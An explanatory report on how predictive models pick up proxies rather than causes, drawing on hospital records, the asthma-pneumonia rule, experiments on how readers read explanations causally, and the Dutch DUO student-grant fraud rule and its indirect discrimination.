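Records contain the decisions of the people who made them as well as facts about the person they describe. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. For 233 of 272 common types of laboratory test (86%), whether someone had ordered the test was associated with the patient's survival three years later, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the timing of the test predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

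Hospital routine explains much of this. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, reports that staff usually take blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for ward rounds three or four hours later. A sample taken at another time may mean the patient has suddenly got worse. The hour of the test then reflects a doctor's or nurse's judgement, which may draw on things that laboratory tests don't measure.

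Researchers do sometimes mistake a proxy for a cause, though in subtler ways than concluding that morning blood tests would help patients live longer. The review describes a daily rise and fall in the blood sugar of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that it came at least partly from staff testing sicker patients more often. Predictions based on when tests are done would fail in a hospital with a different routine, or in the same hospital if it began testing everyone through the night.

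A missing test can also be informative. In the pneumonia model, patients with no recorded level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work badly, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues took this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. They may be right, but Cooper and colleagues, who used the same database, explain that it stored both normal and unmentioned values as zero, so some of the low risk may come from normal results.

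### Asthma and pneumonia

*asthma → intensive care → survival*

Earlier decisions can even make a danger look like protection. In the mid-1990s, Cooper and colleagues worked on a project to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their data covered 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the rest. Each model picked out a given share of patients as likely survivors, and its error rate was the proportion of those who had died. For shares between 10% and 60%, all eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

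One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. Caruana, who worked on the project, later recounted with colleagues that one of these rules assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data. Doctors usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

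Caruana and colleagues' explanation is medically plausible, but it rests on their account, and they do not give figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how many lives this saved. The project's data included only patients in hospital, and its researchers had already recognised the general problem this created. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, noted that their rules predicted the risk of dying in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated that applying such predictions to home treatment meant assuming that anyone with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but asthma patients were an exception. Sending patients home at random would have tested the assumption, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some of the patients sent home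 would have been severely ill.

The rule was easy to spot because it could be read on its own, even though the full sets contained between 90 and 427 rules. Caruana and colleagues reason that the project's neural networks, its most accurate models, must have picked up the same pattern, but nobody could see it there. The researchers knew how to correct a network for asthma, such as by removing the variable or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not know what else might need correcting. If pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home.

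The project instead chose logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight and converts the total into a probability. Its weight for asthma also lowered the predicted risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients for the 2015 paper, and their additive model again gave asthma a negative score. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranked the one who died as the higher risk 85.8% of the time, slightly more often than logistic regression (84.3%). The additive model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

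They describe two ways to repair the asthma term:

- Delete it, so that asthma has no effect on the score. The average score of each term is zero across the training data, so removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole.
- Have an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

Neither of these simple edits recovers the true risk of treating someone with asthma at home. Deleting the term gives asthma patients the same score as others with the same findings, which is still too low if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. Redrawing it requires a number that isn't in the records, because every patient in them was in hospital. Either edit would probably also make the model look less accurate on the test patients, because they received the same care as the patients in the training data. Retraining without the asthma variable might bring the problem back through chronic lung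 disease or another correlated variable. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a variable and retraining the model can change the remaining curves.

### Selection into the data

*long journey → reaches hospital alive ← milder injury*

A model can also find a link that exists only among the people in its records. Suppose some badly injured people die on long journeys to hospital. Those who survive a long journey will tend to have milder injuries than those who arrive after a short one, so hospital records may show fewer deaths among people who travelled further. *Association of Time to Definitive Hemostasis With Mortality*, a study of patients with injuries to solid organs, argues that because of this bias, longer transport times would be associated with fewer deaths in hospital even if ambulance crews gave no treatment.

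A model that included distance could therefore predict a lower risk for longer journeys, even though long journeys are dangerous. A hospital could still use it to predict that someone who has just arrived from far away is likely to be stable. But an ambulance service that used it at the roadside, where the most severely injured people are still alive, would badly underestimate the risk of a long journey.

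A hospital's own decisions can select patients in the same way. In the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, being under two months old lowers a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital, partly because hospitals do not send home newborns who seem to be at risk. If a hospital discharged newborns sooner because of their low scores, more of them would probably have to come back.

Researchers can also introduce selection by keeping only people with plenty of data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in class four on a standard scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest class, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. A developer who drops patients with few test results will therefore mostly remove healthy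 people, and the resulting model may not work for them.

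## How readers turn a rule into a cause

The first court's list links the outer districts with missed hearings but does not give a reason why people there miss them. Readers may supply one themselves. Several research teams have run experiments on how people do this, but few used a tree or a rule list. Most used explanations of more complicated models, so their results apply to interpretable models only by analogy.

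### One sentence of explanation

*Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* (Myint et al., 2018) reports the largest experiment, which did not involve AI. In it, 20,257 students in an online data analysis course answered a quiz question. The course had already taught them to tell an inferential analysis, which finds an association and extends it to a wider population, from a causal one, which estimates how changing one thing affects another. The question described a random sample of people in which smoking and lung cancer were associated, and asked which kind of analysis this was, with inferential as the right answer.

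Some students, chosen at random, read an extra sentence in which the imaginary researchers said they thought the relationship existed because cigarette smoke contains substances known to cause cancer. The sentence added no data, but it nearly doubled the share of students who called the analysis causal, from 16.6% to 31.8% among the 5,088 who had the same four answer choices. When the course ran again later that year, the extra sentence raised the share from 14.3% to 34.2%.

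Smoking does cause lung cancer, and Myint et al. acknowledge that this probably made the effect larger. Students may have answered from what they knew about smoking rather than from the study description. The question also tested whether they could classify an analysis, which is slightly different from testing what they believed about the world. Still, these students were taking a course on the distinction it tested, and most people who read a risk score have never been taught it.

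### The office plant

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested explanations of a fictional AI system's predictions. The explanations were counterfactual, meaning that they described a change in someone's data that would have changed the prediction. In the first experiment, 93 people from an online panel in Britain and Ireland imagined advising a friend who wanted a higher salary. Of the nine factors they considered, some, such as an advanced degree, might well raise a salary. Others were more likely to result from a higher salary, such as renting a penthouse, or had little to do with it, such as owning an office plant.

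Tešić and Hahn divided the participants at random into three groups:

- 30 people heard nothing about an AI system.
- 31 people learned that a system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- 32 people learned the same and also read an explanation for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

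Everyone then rated each factor from 0 to 100 on two questions. For an office plant, for example, they rated whether they would expect people who have one to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of earning more. The first rating measures how well people think the factor predicts salary. The second is closer to measuring whether they think it affects salary, since buying a plant to earn more makes sense only if the plant would help.

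People who read the explanations gave stronger recommendations to act on the factors than either of the other groups did (p < 0.001, so a gap at least this large would arise less than once in a thousand times if the explanations had no effect). But they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of a high salary than people who had seen only the prediction did.

The effect was small, with the groups accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers. Recommendations for the office plant stayed low in every group, so most participants were only a little less opposed to the idea. The explanations had no clear effect on recommendations about an advanced degree or the choice between public and private employers, which people were already inclined to recommend.

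The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the word "if" from the effect of knowing more about the model. People who saw only the prediction knew that the system used office plants, but not whether owning one raised or lowered the predicted salary. People who saw an explanation learned the direction, and that this one change would have been enough to change the prediction. A fourth group that received the same facts in a table would have helped.

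### What "if" and "because" usually mean

Even so, the wording probably matters. In everyday speech, "if you had left earlier, you would have caught the train" explains why someone missed it. Tešić and Hahn describe earlier research about a runner who lost a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue. People blamed the painkiller when the runner could have taken another without that side effect, and blamed it less when the alternative would also have caused fatigue. They judged the cause by imagining what would have happened otherwise, and a counterfactual explanation encourages readers to do the same.

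The sentence about the office plant is a true causal statement about the model, because changing the entry for office plants changes the output. In the same way, changing a defendant's recorded address changes what the court's list predicts. "She is high risk because she lives in an outer district" correctly explains the list's prediction, but it is false as an explanation of her actual risk. A reader who understands the list perfectly can still confuse the two meanings.

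Readers make this mistake more easily when they can think of a story that explains the rule. A judge may imagine long bus journeys from the outer districts, and could not tell from the three lines that the courthouse is equally easy to reach from everywhere. Once the story seems to explain the rule, the judge has less reason to ask about working hours.

Specialists make similar mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) examines methods that divide a prediction among a model's input variables, and lists causal claims that published research has based on them. One is that a variable matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", when the method measured only how much each contributed to the model's output. Such a claim needs a separate causal model.

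This account fits the results, but neither experiment tested it directly. Myint et al. added a new reason along with the word "because", and Tešić and Hahn added new facts along with the word "if".

### What people read into a tree

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) trained a real decision tree and, for comparison, a logistic regression to predict diabetes from medical records. The tree used only three measurements and was right 77% of the time. Of 200 participants in Britain, 99 saw explanations of the tree and 101 saw explanations of the regression. Almost four in five said they knew little or nothing about machine learning.

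Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a ranking of its variables by importance, a chart of how the prediction changed with two of the variables, and a counterfactual. For each kind, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, a ranking shows how heavily the model relies on body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk. Someone who sees only the ranking should therefore answer "cannot infer" to a statement that higher values would raise the risk.

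Participants were much better at using the information they were given than at noticing what was missing. The answerable statement was judged correctly by 85% of those shown the chart and 50% of those shown the model itself. On the unanswerable statements, counterfactuals produced the best result of any kind of explanation, with 39% correct. Among participants shown the ranking or the model itself, those who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who realised they could not.

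People who saw explanations of the tree noticed missing information less often than those who saw explanations of the regression, though the difference barely reached statistical significance. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a model that looks easy to understand may be easier to misread. If so, this would matter a good deal for short trees and rule lists.

Readers of the tree also tended to assume that the variable in its first question was the most important. This can be wrong even as a description of the model. When the court beside the motorway puts reported transport first in its tree, the district still accounts for most of the drop in impurity, the measure of importance that Xuan and colleagues used. A court that wanted to play down its use of addresses could put another question first without changing any predictions.

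All these mistakes concern the model. The study shows that people read too much into trees, but it did not test whether anyone thought the measurements in the tree caused diabetes.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports five online experiments on how plausible people find rules produced by a machine-learning program, usually comparing a shorter rule with a longer one. The experiments did not measure whether people believed that a rule names a cause, but a reader who finds a rule plausible is probably less likely to look for another explanation. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) considers how known errors of judgement could affect people's reading of such rules, and notes that there is little research on the subject.

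### Rules that look acceptable

Law students are closer to the people who use risk models in court. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 47 of them which of the 37 variables in an American bail dataset a model should use or leave out. The students most clearly favored leaving out race and gender, and most often chose to include previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

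Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and leaving out the two variables the students wanted. The model was a readable set of if-then rules, but they treated it as a black box and built three other sets of rules to imitate it. Each imitation matched the original's predictions for 97% to 99% of defendants. In the second stage, 41 of the students each saw the original or one of the imitations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

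| Rules the students saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail and failures to appear | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Imitation A | Included | Included | 10% |
| Imitation B | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Imitation C | Left out | Included | 88% |

All the students judged the same model. Only about ten people saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between those figures and the other two is much too wide to be chance. The students' written reasons support this, since they mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The imitations worked because other variables in the data correlate with race and gender, so rules that omit both can still sort defendants in almost the same way.

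Lakkaraju and Bastani present this as a danger of explaining black boxes, but publishing a model's real rules, as a supporter of interpretable models might suggest, would not necessarily remove it. A court could adopt imitation C as its model, and the published rules would then describe completely and accurately how it calculates. The students would probably approve of this model, even though it would treat about 98% of defendants exactly as the distrusted model does.

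The experiment measured trust, not beliefs about causes. A student may think it fair to base a decision on an earlier failure to appear without thinking that it causes later failures. Still, the results suggest that people judge rules largely by whether the variables look relevant and fair, and a proxy can look both relevant and fair.

### Counsellors who disagreed with a variable

Only one of the experiments involved professionals doing their own work. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union, who must estimate each newly unemployed person's risk of being out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, the counsellors received predictions from XGBoost, a program whose models add up the results of many decision trees and are too large to read.

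At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw a rating of low, medium or high risk and a score. At three others, 79 counsellors also saw the six variables that had contributed most to the rating, according to an explanation method called SHAP. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

The model tended to assign a higher risk to people with a college education. The counsellors seem to have believed the opposite, because those who saw no explanations often lowered the ratings of graduates. Across 5,728 high-risk ratings, displaying college education among the reasons made the counsellors' final assessments about ten percentage points less accurate. Most of this loss came from cases in which they overruled the model. The display also made them less confident when they overruled the model and more confident when they kept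 its rating.

Wan and colleagues think that the display drew counsellors' attention to education at the expense of other variables, so they gave it too much causal weight. A degree can help predict unemployment without causing it, but a counsellor who sees "college education" among the reasons for a high risk may read it as a claim that education causes unemployment. The counsellor may then find the claim absurd and discard the whole rating, including the parts that rest on other variables. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the counsellors' decisions and did not ask them what they thought the variable meant.

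If this reading is right, mistaking a proxy for a cause can do harm in two ways. Tom's advisers became slightly more willing to accept a useless recommendation, while the counsellors rejected useful predictions. Similarly, a judge who finds the outer-district rule plausible might give the address too much weight, while one who finds it implausible might ignore a fairly accurate warning.

The experiment assigned whole job centres to one version or the other, and with only six centres, some other difference between them might have affected the results. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, argues that the counsellors were comparable and that differences between centres are highly unlikely to explain the findings. The follow-up also covered the pandemic, when graduates' prospects may have been unusual. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion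 to the period of the pilot and accept that counsellors' beliefs could improve on the model in other circumstances.

### Whether warnings help

The obvious remedy is to tell readers that the model has only found correlations. Tešić and Hahn tried this in their second experiment, with 271 new participants. They used the same three groups as before and gave half of each group a note. For people who read explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Participants saw the note on its own page and again before answering the questions.

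Among people who read the explanations, those who also saw the warning gave lower recommendation ratings than those who didn't (p = 0.01). Their ratings were about the same as those of people who saw only the prediction, but higher than those of people who were told nothing about an AI system. The warning removed the extra effect of the explanations, but knowing that an AI system used a factor still seemed to make people more willing to recommend it.

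These conditions favoured the warning. Participants read it minutes before answering, and some may have lowered their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted. A standard sentence at the foot of a court report would probably have less effect, especially on a judge who has seen it many times.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also warned all their law students in advance that the explanations were correlational and not causal, yet most of those who saw imitations B and C trusted the model. Every student received the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it had any effect, but it was clearly not enough to prevent this trust. The warning also addressed a different problem, because a student could understand that the rules were correlational and still not realise that the model used race. Six other students could explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated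 defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

More specific help seems to work better. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people, who often made up an answer when an explanation did not contain what they wanted to know. For instance, seven assumed that the factors in a counterfactual must have been the most important ones in the original prediction. More explanations did not reliably correct this, partly because people used them to confirm what they already thought.

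The researchers then tested 316 people online. Some saw a breakdown of how much each variable had contributed to one applicant's score, and others saw curves showing how the score would change if one variable changed. A third of each group had only this explanation. Another third could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation could not answer a question and why. For the final third, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that contained the answer. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. The table shows how often people recognised the test questions that the original explanation could not answer.

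| Help before the test | Breakdown of contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Told what the explanation could not show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Told this and given a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Even with the most help, people missed more than a third of the gaps, though they had just spent about seven minutes asking the chatbot around twelve questions. The questions were also about what the model did, not causes in the world. The researchers draw on studies of learning in which people gave up a mistaken idea more readily when they were given a better one to replace it.

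If the same holds for causes, a court should warn that living in the outer district is only correlated with missing hearings, and also explain that many people there work on call and cannot get away for one. The court can give this explanation only if someone has found out about the working hours. If it guesses at a reason, the results of Myint et al. suggest that some readers will treat the guess as an established cause.

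### Whom and what the experiments leave out

Most of the participants were members of the public who answered online questions about fictional people, with nothing at stake. Professionals might be more careful, or they might have firmer preconceptions about the people they deal with. Practice alone may not correct them, since the employment counsellors received no feedback on whether their assessments were right. None of these experiments involved judges, though other researchers have studied how judges use risk scores.

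The biggest gap in these studies is that none showed people a short tree or rule list containing a known proxy and asked what would happen if someone changed that variable. A study could easily do this by giving one group the outer-district list and another a list that uses on-call work, then asking both whether defendants would attend more often if they moved to the centre. A third group could get the same information as a table of percentages, without "if" or "because", to help show how much of the mistake comes from the form of the rule.

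## A student grant rule that used distance from the parents' home

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) used a short scoring rule to help choose which students to check for grant fraud. The grant was for students who lived away from their parents, but some claimed it while still living at home. DUO gave every recipient a score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and the distance between the student's registered address and the parents' address. The rule was easy to follow and did not include origin, but it put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage.

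### Reading the rule

DUO later commissioned a review from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing bias") sets out the formula:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + extra points)

The education factor is 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The extra points, at most 30, go to some students over 20 who have stayed at one address for years. Most of the score comes from a table of points for age and distance. For two students with no extra points, the results are:

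| Distance from parents | Aged 18, lower vocational | Aged 22, university |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km, different postcode | 120 | 68 |
| 2–5 km | 102 | 52 |
| 10–20 km | 60 | 24 |
| Over 50 km | 24 | 12 |

DUO treated scores of 60 and above as high risk. An inspector could see at once that distance mattered most. Living within 1 km of the parents rather than over 50 km away multiplied both scores by at least five, while type of education changed a score by a factor of 1.5 at most. The inspector could also accurately tell the 18-year-old that she scored 120 because she is young, takes a lower vocational course and lives close to her parents.

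Distance also looks like a sensible reason for suspicion. A student who secretly lives at home needs another address to register at, and an aunt's flat around the corner is more convenient than a room across the country because the student can collect the post and get there quickly if an inspector calls. DUO staff had also found families who registered their children at each other's addresses. Distance may even be a partial cause of misuse, because some students would find the pretence harder to keep up if their parents moved 100 km away. But students also have honest reasons to stay close, such as a local college or a family that needs their help.

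### A rule that people wrote

People selected these variables without a program. DUO's predecessor and a team of social-fraud investigators in the Twente region began developing the rule in a pilot project, which several large cities joined in 2010. According to Algorithm Audit, they relied on experience and "common sense" and searched lists of students by hand. They also considered the distance to the student's college, the number of people registered at an address and the timing of moves.

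In 2010 DUO set the weights partly from the records of 934 students, but nobody documented how it had selected those students, and Algorithm Audit could not reconstruct the analysis. If many of them were already under suspicion, the weights may simply have reflected the investigators' earlier suspicions.

The education minister pointed out in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the system was not self-learning and used no artificial intelligence, so a ban on machine learning would not have prevented the problem. In one respect this makes the rule harder to defend. A tree-building program at least compares its candidate variables on past records, whereas DUO's staff started with criteria that made sense to them. Other people were likely to find the same criteria plausible and see little reason to question them.

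In 2021 guidance that Algorithm Audit quotes, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights warned that people often confuse correlation with cause when they draw on experience, and so build prejudices into their criteria. If officials then check one group more often, they will catch more offenders in it, which seems to confirm that they were right to focus on that group.

### How well the rule predicted misuse

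DUO found misuse among 38.9% of the 3,179 students it checked in 2014 and 35.3% of the 934 it checked in 2019. In random samples, the rates were 3.6% in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017. DUO's selection thus found misuse about ten times as often as random sampling, but staff chose the students for these checks by hand after seeing the scores, so the difference cannot be attributed to the rule alone.

The random samples make it possible to test the rule by itself. The table combines Algorithm Audit's counts into broader groups and shows how many students in each had misused the grant.

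| | 2014 sample (387 students) | 2017 sample (293 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60 or more | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 2 of 111 (1.8%) |
| Lower score or no rating | 7 of 338 (2.1%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |
| Within 5 km of parents | 10 of 71 (14.1%) | 1 of 92 (1.1%) |
| Further away or distance unknown | 4 of 316 (1.3%) | 10 of 201 (5.0%) |

In 2014 both the score and distance worked well. In 2017 the pattern reversed, but with only 11 cases of misuse this could easily be due to chance. Unlike the 2014 sample, the 2017 sample contained only vocational students, because the government had abolished the grant for new students in higher education in 2015. When Algorithm Audit looked at only the vocational students in the 2014 sample, the differences by distance were not statistically significant either, though there were only 68 of these students.

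DUO considered changing the rule in 2015 but kept it. From then on, DUO increasingly used the rule to score vocational students, although neither random sample had shown that it worked for them. The high rate of misuse found among students checked in 2019 does not establish whether it did. Staff may have used other information to pick students who were likely to be misusing the grant, or DUO may have been too ready to conclude that the students it visited were misusing it.

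The other two criteria, age and type of education, had less support than distance. Algorithm Audit found no consistent link between either one and misuse. The government later accepted, in answers to the Tweede Kamer, that type of education had not been a justified criterion.

### What else distance tracked

DUO did not record students' origins, so a comparison became possible only in 2024, when Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied figures on the origins of grant recipients. It counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. These students tended to live closer to their parents after moving out, and more of them were in vocational education. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that they were twice as likely as students of Dutch descent to be rated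 high risk by the rule.

So far, this report has used "proxy" to mean a stand-in for a cause. In discussions of discrimination, the word usually means a stand-in for a *protected characteristic*, such as ethnic origin or sex. The law forbids or limits treating people differently based on these traits. For example, Algorithm Audit describes membership of a women's student society as a proxy for being a woman.

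*Proxy discrimination* is, roughly, treating people worse on the basis of a protected characteristic through such a stand-in. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), Michael Carl Tschantz shows that researchers disagree about whether to define it by a statistical association, a causal effect or intention. DUO's rule fits a statistical definition but would not fit one that required intention, since Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone had meant to discriminate.

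European law has a related concept, *indirect discrimination*, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Living near one's parents might make misuse easier, and so partly cause it, while also being a proxy for ethnic origin. Proving that distance affects misuse would therefore not have cleared the rule of discrimination. Removing distance from the rule would not have been enough to break the link with origin either, because type of education was also associated with origin.

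### The audit of the 2014 students

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could find the affected students without any data on origin. Of the 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014, they excluded 34,050 who had no risk rating, for example because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived. Their program then repeatedly divided the rest into groups with similar education, age and distance, to find groups that the rule rated differently.

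They estimated each group's origins only afterwards, using the figures from Statistics Netherlands, which gave the share of students with a non-European background for every combination of education, age and distance.

| Group | Students | High risk under the rule | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at university, mostly far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
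| More often vocational and close to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences in risk ratings were expected, because the program formed the groups from the same variables that the rule used. The differences in estimated origin are more informative, because neither the rule nor the program had data on origin. The group that the rule rated high risk most often also had by far the largest estimated share of students with a non-European background. The pattern was similar in 2019, when the program found two groups. In one, 46% of students were rated high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%. However, the groups also differ in education and age, so the audit does not show how much of the disparity came from distance alone.

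Aggregate data like this can show that a rule affects one population more than another, but not what happened to any particular student. The figures of 50% and 41% may not describe the same people, so from them alone, anywhere from none to all of the students with a non-European background in that group could have been rated high risk. The direct comparison, in which the rule rated these students high risk twice as often, is better evidence. Neither result shows whether the ratings were correct, because DUO had investigated only 3,179 of the students from 2014.

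The rule accounts for only part of the unequal treatment. After the scoring, DUO employees went through lists of students and picked some for home visits. Their instructions were to look for students registered near their parents, so distance counted twice. In 2014, students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. The lists also showed names, and the instructions excluded student houses.

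Erasmus Magazine reports that staff selected students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as other students, and 1.8 times as often even within the low-risk group. Statistics Netherlands said it could not tell whether the officials were prejudiced, because the instructions could also have produced this result.

### Why reading the rule did not reveal the bias

The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO that these criteria might be biased. Holstege and colleagues write that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years. This may be an overstatement, since Erasmus Magazine reported that DUO received several warnings about ethnic profiling. Some people may have noticed who was getting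 the visits without connecting this to the criteria.

DUO re-examined the rule in about 2019, after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It correctly concluded that the rule did not discriminate directly, because the rule did not use origin. It seems not to have considered indirect discrimination. To find that, DUO would have needed to know how far students of different origins live from their parents, which it could not have learned from the rule itself.

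Algorithm Audit points out that DUO never consulted students when it developed the rule, and that they might have questioned its assumptions. The rule eventually came under suspicion because of its outcomes. In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO's accusations, and the lawyers reported that 367 of 376 had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer may not be typical, but the figure prompted questions in parliament, and DUO stopped using the rule that June.

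### Refunds and a court ruling

On 1 March 2024, the education minister concluded that the checks had involved indirect discrimination and apologised on behalf of the government, according to the ministry's letter *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar conclusion that November. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), the authority found that DUO had no objective justification for the distinctions it made and had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

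Meanwhile, one student had appealed against a decision that DUO had made after checking where she lived. On 29 October 2024 the district court of Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because the selection process had discriminated indirectly. According to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024), DUO could not use the evidence and had no other basis for its decision. The court therefore annulled the decision, according to a ministry note to the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house. The annulment did not depend on whether she lived at her registered address.

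The government expected the same problem with the evidence in other cases. In November 2024 it decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from these checks between 2012 and June 2023. It set aside €61 million to refund more than 10,000 students, according to the LINDA. magazine article *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*. DUO began the repayments in September 2025.

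In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for damages. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) announces offers of €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 people who had a home visit and a financial penalty, and €500 to about 12,000 who had only a visit. The ministry expects this to cost a further €80 million, about half of it for administration. Some of the money will go to people who did live with their parents, because the ministry treats the evidence in every case as unlawfully obtained.

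## What goes wrong when decisions act on a proxy

DUO used its rule to decide which students to visit, and for that it only needed to know who was probably misusing the grant. Many other decisions are meant to change the outcome the model predicts. A court wants defendants to attend, and an employment service wants people to find work. A model can predict these outcomes well and still be a poor guide to improving them.

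### Observing a value and changing it

In the city with the courthouse beside the motorway, people miss hearings because they lack transport. The tree predicts a 34% chance of a missed hearing for outer residents and 16% for inner residents, so an official might conclude that the court should help people move to the inner district. If all 500 outer residents moved, the tree would predict 80 missed hearings among them instead of 170. They would still miss 170, because moving would not give anyone a car or a lift.

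The official has confused two probabilities, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation keeps apart:

- P(Y | X = x) is the probability of outcome Y among people who already have the value x.
- P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone gave everyone the value x and changed nothing else directly.

For the inner district, the two calculations are:

P(missed | district = inner) = 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.16

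P(missed | do(district = inner)) = 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.25

Both lines use the same rates of missed hearings, 40% without transport and 10% with it. The first line weights them using the 20% of current inner-district residents who lack transport. The second uses the 50% of all defendants who lack it, because moving everyone to the inner district would not change who has transport. The same calculations for the outer district give 0.34 and 0.25. The court therefore observes a difference of 18 percentage points between the districts, but moving people between them would not change how often they miss hearings.

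People who have transport miss 10% of hearings, and people who were given it would also miss 10%, but only because nothing else in the example influences both transport and attendance. In real records, people with cars might also be healthier, and then transport's effect on attendance would look larger than it is, even though transport is a real cause.

The tree contains only the first kind of probability. To calculate the second, the court would need to have accurate data on transport and know that moving house does not affect transport.

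### A shuttle from the outer district

Suppose the court starts a free shuttle that gives every outer resident transport. Their rate of missed hearings falls to 10%, or 50 hearings, while the inner district stays at 16%, or 80. The old tree still predicts 34% for the outer district and 16% for the inner, so it now ranks the districts in the wrong order.

If the court keeps flagging outer residents, it will flag the more reliable half of its defendants. Each unpredicted missed hearing still counts three times as much as a false alarm. With that weighting, flagging the outer district used to produce fewer weighted errors than flagging nobody (570 against 750), but it now produces more (690 against 390). A tree based on accurate transport data would still be right, as long as clerks recorded the shuttle as transport.

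The court could retrain its tree once it had enough new records, but the new tree could mislead in another way. It would predict a 10% chance that outer residents miss their hearings, and an official might cancel the shuttle because they seemed reliable. The rate would then return to 34%. The asthma rule could lead to the same mistake, since asthma patients had a low risk of dying only because of the care they received.

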